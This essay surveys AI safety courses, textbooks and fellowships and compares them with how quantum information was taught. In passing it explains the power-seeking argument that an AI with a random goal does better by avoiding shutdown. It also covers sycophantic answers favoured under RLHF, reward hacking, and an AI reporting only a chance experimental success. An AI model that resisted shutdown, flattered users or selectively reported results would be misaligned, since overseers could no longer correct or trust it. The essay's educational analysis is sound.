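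The circuit model's influence is harder to judge. Only one of the book's chapters has circuits in its title, but the later chapters on algorithms and error correction depend on them. DiVincenzo complained about the missing material on computing by teleportation, but he didn't say that learning circuits had held anybody back. There are good reasons to teach circuits first, since circuits and cluster states can efficiently solve the same problems and counting gates gives everyone a common measure of the work involved. These reasons are less help to someone designing a machine, because models that are equally powerful in theory can differ greatly in how hard they are to build.

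## Building a common curriculum for AI safety researchers

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, which means getting a system to do what people intend. Like quantum information in the 1990s, the field draws people from several disciplines, but newcomers in late 2026 have plenty of introductions to choose from. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, recommends 67 resources, including several rival courses.

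Much of this material comes from small organizations outside universities. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wrote in *About This Course* (2024) that his alignment class was, as far as he knew, the fifth regular course on the subject at a major university. More universities now teach it, but many people still start learning it outside them.

### Introductions for beginners

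BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, grew out of a local group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The group was in Cambridge and worked with Richard Ngo, a researcher who had been at DeepMind and OpenAI, according to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023). Their course was first called AGI Safety Fundamentals and later AI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

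The current version of the course is free and online, and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. For each unit, participants do two to three hours of reading and writing, then discuss it for two hours in groups of about eight with someone who works in the field. The course is for researchers, engineers and people early in their careers. They should already know roughly how developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. BlueDot has a two-hour course for those who don't.

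The main topics are:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers
- interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model
- evaluations, which test what a model can do and what it tends to do
- AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm
- scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems that may know more than their supervisors

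The last of the six units, listed in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, helps participants choose what to work on and where to apply.

BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that "100s" of them now work on making AI go well. If "100s" means 200 to 999, that is about 2% to 10% of the total, which also includes people who took courses in governance or biosecurity. Some trainees would have found such work anyway, and others may have wanted only to understand the subject.

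The nearest thing to a standard textbook is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. It is available in print and as a free download. It begins with four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, a race to build AI, failures inside organizations, and AI systems that escape human control. The next chapter covers the basics of AI, so readers don't need a course in machine learning first. The book relates the four risks to later chapters on governance, collective action problems, safety engineering, and the safety of individual AI systems.

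Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, covers far more social science than BlueDot's technical course. Hendrycks says a shortened and updated version is available free on Coursera, in three modules. There is also a taught course that ends with four weeks of projects. The prize-winning projects from 2025, listed in *Featured Projects*, cover topics ranging from attacks on groups of AI agents to China's computing power.

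*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). It is based on a for-credit seminar at two of France's leading universities, the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and ENS Paris-Saclay. The Atlas team wrote on Manifund, a fundraising website, that the seminar's syllabus was loosely inspired by AI Safety Fundamentals. CeSIA lists courses in Paris, Vancouver and Brazil that use the Atlas. Participants can usually earn a certificate by attending 80% of the sessions, reading the book and submitting a project. The certificate shows that they took part, but not how well they understood the material.

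### Programmes that train researchers

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time programme in London for people who can already program well. In summer 2026 it ran for five weeks. An optional first week covered neural networks. The next three weeks covered interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding some of its actions) and evaluations, and the last week was for projects. Participants mostly work through programming exercises in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. ARENA had 571 applicants that summer, and 26 people finished the programme. Twelve of them had or were working towards doctorates, in subjects including epidemiology and particle physics.

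ARENA participants rated their own skills out of 10 at the start and end of the five-week course. The average rating rose from 3.7 to about 6.3 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. Participants probably learned a lot, but someone who has just finished a demanding course may overrate what they can do. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test. It could set a similar test on the last day, with new problems on the material taught, and compare the results with the ratings.

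Six participants had a confirmed full-time job in AI safety when the ARENA programme ended, but all six had accepted or been offered the job before it began. Another six were applying for particular jobs, and two of those applications came about because the applicants were at ARENA. These two applications are the clearest sign that the programme helped anyone find work, though ARENA collected the figures on the last day and more may have followed.

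MATS is a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, usually lasting 12 weeks, in which each fellow works with an experienced mentor. Its seven tracks include governance, computer security, mathematical theory and experiments on models. Fellows get a stipend of $1,250 a week, housing or help paying for it, and money for computing. More than 80% of fellows who apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding get it.

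According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part in its program since late 2021 and have helped write more than 220 papers, and 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Like the results from Waterloo's undergraduate school, these figures have no comparison group.

Surveys of alumni can't fill this gap. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four programmes replied to a survey by MATS, a response rate of 46%. Another survey, in 2025, had 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the 2025 survey, warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer, and that respondents' opinions about what MATS did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

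### University courses

Boaz Barak's graduate course at Harvard, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), is the easiest university course for outsiders to follow because he publishes lecture videos and students' notes. It requires mathematical maturity, probability, information theory, an undergraduate course in machine learning and enough Python to train a simple network. The topics of its 13 lectures include training, attacks on models, interpretability, economics and military uses. For most lectures, a group of students also carries out an experiment.

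Harvard (2025) collected evaluations from 44 of the 65 students. Only 35 rated the course overall, giving it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. By October 2026 Barak was teaching the course again. The schedule in Barak (2026) moves the lecture on AI systems that help improve AI from sixth to fourth and adds one on what models can do in cyberattacks.

The Fields Institute in Toronto, which held the 2001 summer school on quantum information, is offering a 12-week course on the mathematics of AI safety in autumn 2026, taught by Yevgeny Liokumovich. According to the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026), the course has no formal prerequisites, although it covers learning theory, geometry and game theory. Liokumovich grades students only on a final project, which should make a new contribution to the field. He recommends Hendrycks's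 textbook and the notes from three other university courses, including Barak's and Grosse's.

Beginners at MIT can take a much gentler course. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group organized by students, with no work between meetings. Oxford has tried a format closer to a summer school. The schedule for *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) covers five days in October 2025, with three-hour morning lectures and guest lecturers including Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning.

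### How old the readings are

Barak's 2025 schedule lists 35 readings for three lectures: one on how developers train language models, one on AI that improves AI, and one on scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Barak gives a year for 28 of the readings, which is enough to show how recent they are.

| Year | Training | AI improving AI | Scheming and reward hacking | Total |
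|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2025 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 7 | 28 |

The median publication year of the 28 dated readings is 2023, about two years before Barak taught the course. The seven undated readings could shift the median by at most a year, to 2022 if they were all older than the rest or to 2024 if they were all from 2025. The readings that Barak expected students to finish before class were newer, with six of the eight dated ones from 2024 or 2025.

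In Preskill's notes, by contrast, the median chapter dates from 2015 and the oldest from 1997. These dates aren't directly comparable with those on Barak's list, because the list consists of research papers and the notes synthesize such papers. The main results Preskill taught were just as new when he began teaching, so a reading list for his first course would have been about as recent as Barak's. Lecturers still teach those results, but it is too early to know how many of Barak's 35 readings will be worth assigning in 2050.

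Some readings appear in more than one course, which may be an early sign of a common curriculum. The 2023 edition of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* included a 2020 article on specification gaming, in which a system meets its literal goal without doing what its designers wanted. The article is still a core reading in MIT AI Alignment's *Week 2* in 2026. BlueDot's 2023 unit also included a short account of 2017 research on learning from human preferences, and Barak lists the full paper.

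Other readings have changed quickly. BlueDot's 2023 unit had readings on two early experiments with human feedback and on why AI systems might seek power. The current BlueDot Impact *Unit 2*, on training safer models, has a lesson on further techniques, and its readings include a long plan for making AGI safe and a company's list of research directions. BlueDot has also rearranged its topics since 2023, so some of the older ideas may now be in other units.

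### Which topics are likely to last

ARENA reviews its material regularly because methods in AI safety can go out of date within months. Some topics last much longer than others, and a rough test is whether a topic would still matter if a different kind of AI system replaced today's language models.

| More likely to last | More likely to date |
|---|---|
| probability, optimization and the basics of reinforcement learning | the current recipe for training a reasoning model |
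| how a badly chosen goal leads to bad behaviour | examples of reward hacking by one model |
| how to design an experiment and choose a baseline | one model's test scores, and the software for running the tests |
| why a defence that stops ordinary users may not stop an attacker | particular jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards |
| game theory and the study of incentives | AI companies' present safety policies |

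Some interpretability material applies to any neural network, and some doesn't. ARENA teaches linear probes, which are simple tests on the numbers inside a network. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. With suitable weights, it might detect whether a sentence is in French. In principle, both the method and the main warning about it apply to any network. The warning is that finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

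ARENA also teaches induction heads, parts of a network that help it continue a repeated pattern. If "Mr Dursley" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mr" appears. Researchers found induction heads in transformers, the design behind today's language models, so learning about them may be of little use to someone studying a different design. A course could still teach them as an example of how to analyze a network's parts, provided students can tell the method from the facts about transformers.

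### Four differences from quantum information

Quantum information researchers shared the formalism of quantum mechanics before they had a textbook. AI safety researchers also share a good deal of mathematics, but most of it describes how a system learns, and none of it defines what it means for a system to be safe.

RLHF is a good example. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward r to each answer so that

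P(A is preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the model to give answers with high rewards. But suppose A is flattering and wrong, B is correct, and people still choose A 73% of the time. The formula fits these choices perfectly and gives the wrong answer the higher reward, so people can agree on the formula and still disagree about what the reward should measure. A 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, which MATS features among its fellows' research, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

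Many results in quantum information have also stayed true. The error rate of the three-qubit code is the same today as in 1996, as long as the errors are independent. AI safety has theorems too, such as those in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which was among BlueDot's readings in 2023. In a simple case, an AI system can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each outcome's value is drawn at random in the same way, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the best is among the three with probability 3/4. For most goals, the system therefore does better by staying on.

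That calculation won't go out of date, but its assumptions may not fit real systems. Developers don't choose goals at random, and training doesn't produce perfect planners. Quantum codes depend on assumptions too, but experimentalists can measure whether errors in two qubits are independent. AI safety researchers have no equally straightforward way to measure how closely a trained model resembles the system in the theorem. Many other AI safety findings come from experiments on particular models, and researchers have to repeat those experiments when new models appear.

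The people who entered quantum information also agreed more on what the problem was. In 1996 they could argue about whether anyone would ever build a quantum computer, but they knew what it would mean for one to factor a number. Lecturers in AI safety differ on which topics belong in their courses. An introductory course at Stanford includes fairness, while *AI Safety & Alignment*, a seminar at Princeton, leaves it out because other courses there cover it. Barak includes surveillance and the economy, which aren't on Liokumovich's schedule. Some of this is just how universities divide topics among courses, but a student who has taken one of these courses can't assume that a colleague who took another means the same thing by "safety".

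AI safety has no single venue for its papers, and an equivalent of the quant-ph archive would have to include much that isn't a paper. Barak's three reading lists mix research papers with company reports, blog posts, a talk and an interactive simulation. ARENA publishes its results on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Publishing this way is even quicker than posting to an archive, but newcomers have no one place to look, and nobody can measure the field's growth as easily as Ginsparg did for quantum information by searching one server for "qubit".

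### Whether to agree on a core now

Markov Grey, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and their colleagues on CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS* want a systematic text because AI safety research is so scattered. They say each explanation saves researchers hours of piecing a subject together. This is plausible, but they are promoting their own book.

ARENA participants guessed that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the four taught weeks' material on their own, a saving of more than five weeks. They may not be good judges of this, and much of the saving came from having teachers and a partner, which a common text doesn't provide. One participant thought ARENA hadn't taught the material much faster than studying alone, and that its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all.

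Supporters also hope that a common core will help people from different disciplines work together. An epidemiologist and a particle physicist in the same ARENA class can divide up an experiment because both have learned the same tools. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant for Barak's first course, argues in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that more universities should offer similar courses. He shared the course's material and explained how it was organized so that others could run their own.

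A common core is already spreading to some extent by copying, as Preskill's notes did. Joshua Landes of BlueDot explains in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses* (2026) that anyone can start using its curricula without asking. TAISI (2025), a group in Toronto, describes its eight-week reading list as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment course.

The main argument against settling on a canon now is that the field might choose the wrong questions. If most newcomers spend their first 30 hours on RLHF, interpretability and control, they may come to think of those as the whole subject, and an idea that fits none of them could look like a mistake. Scott Niekum's course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *CS 690S* (Niekum, 2026), avoids some of this risk. It has no textbook and gives an overview of how researchers have tried to design goals and control behaviour, "rather than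 adhering to any particular definition of alignment". It begins with robots and other systems that learn by imitation, which came years before today's chatbots. Students also write a critique of each reading, including one weakness.

Niekum's course has its own definite list of topics, and he doesn't say that other lecturers should give up textbooks. The general argument against a standard textbook is closer to Meyer and colleagues' worry about standardizing quantum information courses, and it is stronger in AI safety. Nielsen and Chuang's omissions did little visible harm to quantum information research, probably because someone who knew the formalism could learn a missing topic later. In AI safety, people disagree about what the problem is, and a reader may not notice that a textbook reflects only one side's view.

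Supporters can reply that a canon doesn't stop anyone from writing a rival. The Atlas is an example, since its authors had used the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and thought that existing courses often neglected important considerations. Supporters can add that a written curriculum is easier to criticize than the habits newcomers would otherwise pick up from a few research groups. Critics can answer that most student groups will copy an existing list, as TAISI did, because that takes an afternoon and writing a new textbook takes years.

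The other worry is that the courses recruit people to one outlook. BlueDot says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to work on AI safety rather than general AI development, and it advertises mainly where people already know about the subject. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the Atlas and also supports ARENA. Even Barak's university course is connected to industry, because he works at both Harvard and OpenAI. He discloses this to students, and he explains in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that OpenAI researchers accept his invitations to lecture more often than others do. He also invited speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent organizations.

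The organizers can fairly reply that a programme that trains people for a particular kind of work may reasonably prefer applicants who want to do it, as medical schools do. According to an early ARENA report, one of the three goals of its second run was to help participants form their own views of different approaches to alignment. ARENA also says it would be equally useful if someone found out that the work didn't suit them. At the end of the summer 2026 programme, though, 25 of the 26 participants still had or wanted jobs in AI safety. They were keen when they arrived, so this is poor evidence that ARENA changed anyone's mind, but it does show that few of them were sceptics.

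Both sides could be right about different parts of a curriculum. Agreeing on how to train a small model, design a fair test and report uncertainty would save time without committing anyone to a theory of what might go wrong. A standard list of threats would be more likely to narrow the range of research. Courses could reduce that risk by assigning at least one serious argument against each approach they teach. Organizers could check whether research is narrowing by comparing the projects of people who learned from BlueDot's list with those of people who didn't.

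### When AI does some of the research

AI systems now do part of the work that these programmes train people for, especially the programming, so lecturers have changed what they expect from students. In 2025 Barak encouraged his class to use AI as much as they could, so he set more ambitious projects and assignments. In spring 2026 Niekum allowed AI for everything except short in-class quizzes, which counted for 20% of the grade. He designed the quizzes so that students who had done the assignments without relying too much on AI would not need to revise. The quizzes would also make it hard for students to hide that they had learned nothing from the assignments.

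ARENA's participants most often asked for more teaching on agentic coding (in which an AI system writes, runs and corrects programs with little supervision), red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight and AI control. They may also be finding it easier to learn alone. The average estimate of how long the interpretability material would take to learn without ARENA fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then 2.4 over three successive runs. Possible reasons are better AI tutors and the summer 2026 group's greater academic experience, which would make studying from papers less daunting.

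If an AI system can run an experiment in an hour, a researcher needs to be better at judging the result. Suppose a system tries 20 changes to a training method, none of which really helps, and uses the common 5% threshold for statistical significance. The chance that at least one change will seem to work is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the system reports only the change that worked, the result will look convincing even if it arose by chance. The researcher has to ask how many changes the system tried, then test the successful one again on new data, where a useless change would have only a 5% chance of passing. Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models, but it matters more when trying 20 changes takes almost no effort. Some ARENA participants wanted clearer guidance on these points, including baselines and statistical significance.

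It is less clear how much people should still build by hand, now that an AI system can write a small language model in minutes. One ARENA participant felt they had learned months of work in the day they spent building GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. People who have made the usual mistakes themselves are also more likely to notice them in a program that an AI system wrote. ARENA could test this by having half of a class build a model while the other half studies the finished code, then asking everyone to find errors in a new program.

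AI tutors may also change what a common text is for. Nielsen and Chuang had to write one book that suited several disciplines. A physicist can now ask an AI system to explain reinforcement learning in terms of physics, and a lawyer can ask for an explanation without equations. But a beginner may not be able to tell when an explanation is wrong. If the physicist and the lawyer work together on a test for deception, they will still need to agree on what counts as deception, which separate conversations with a tutor won't have settled.
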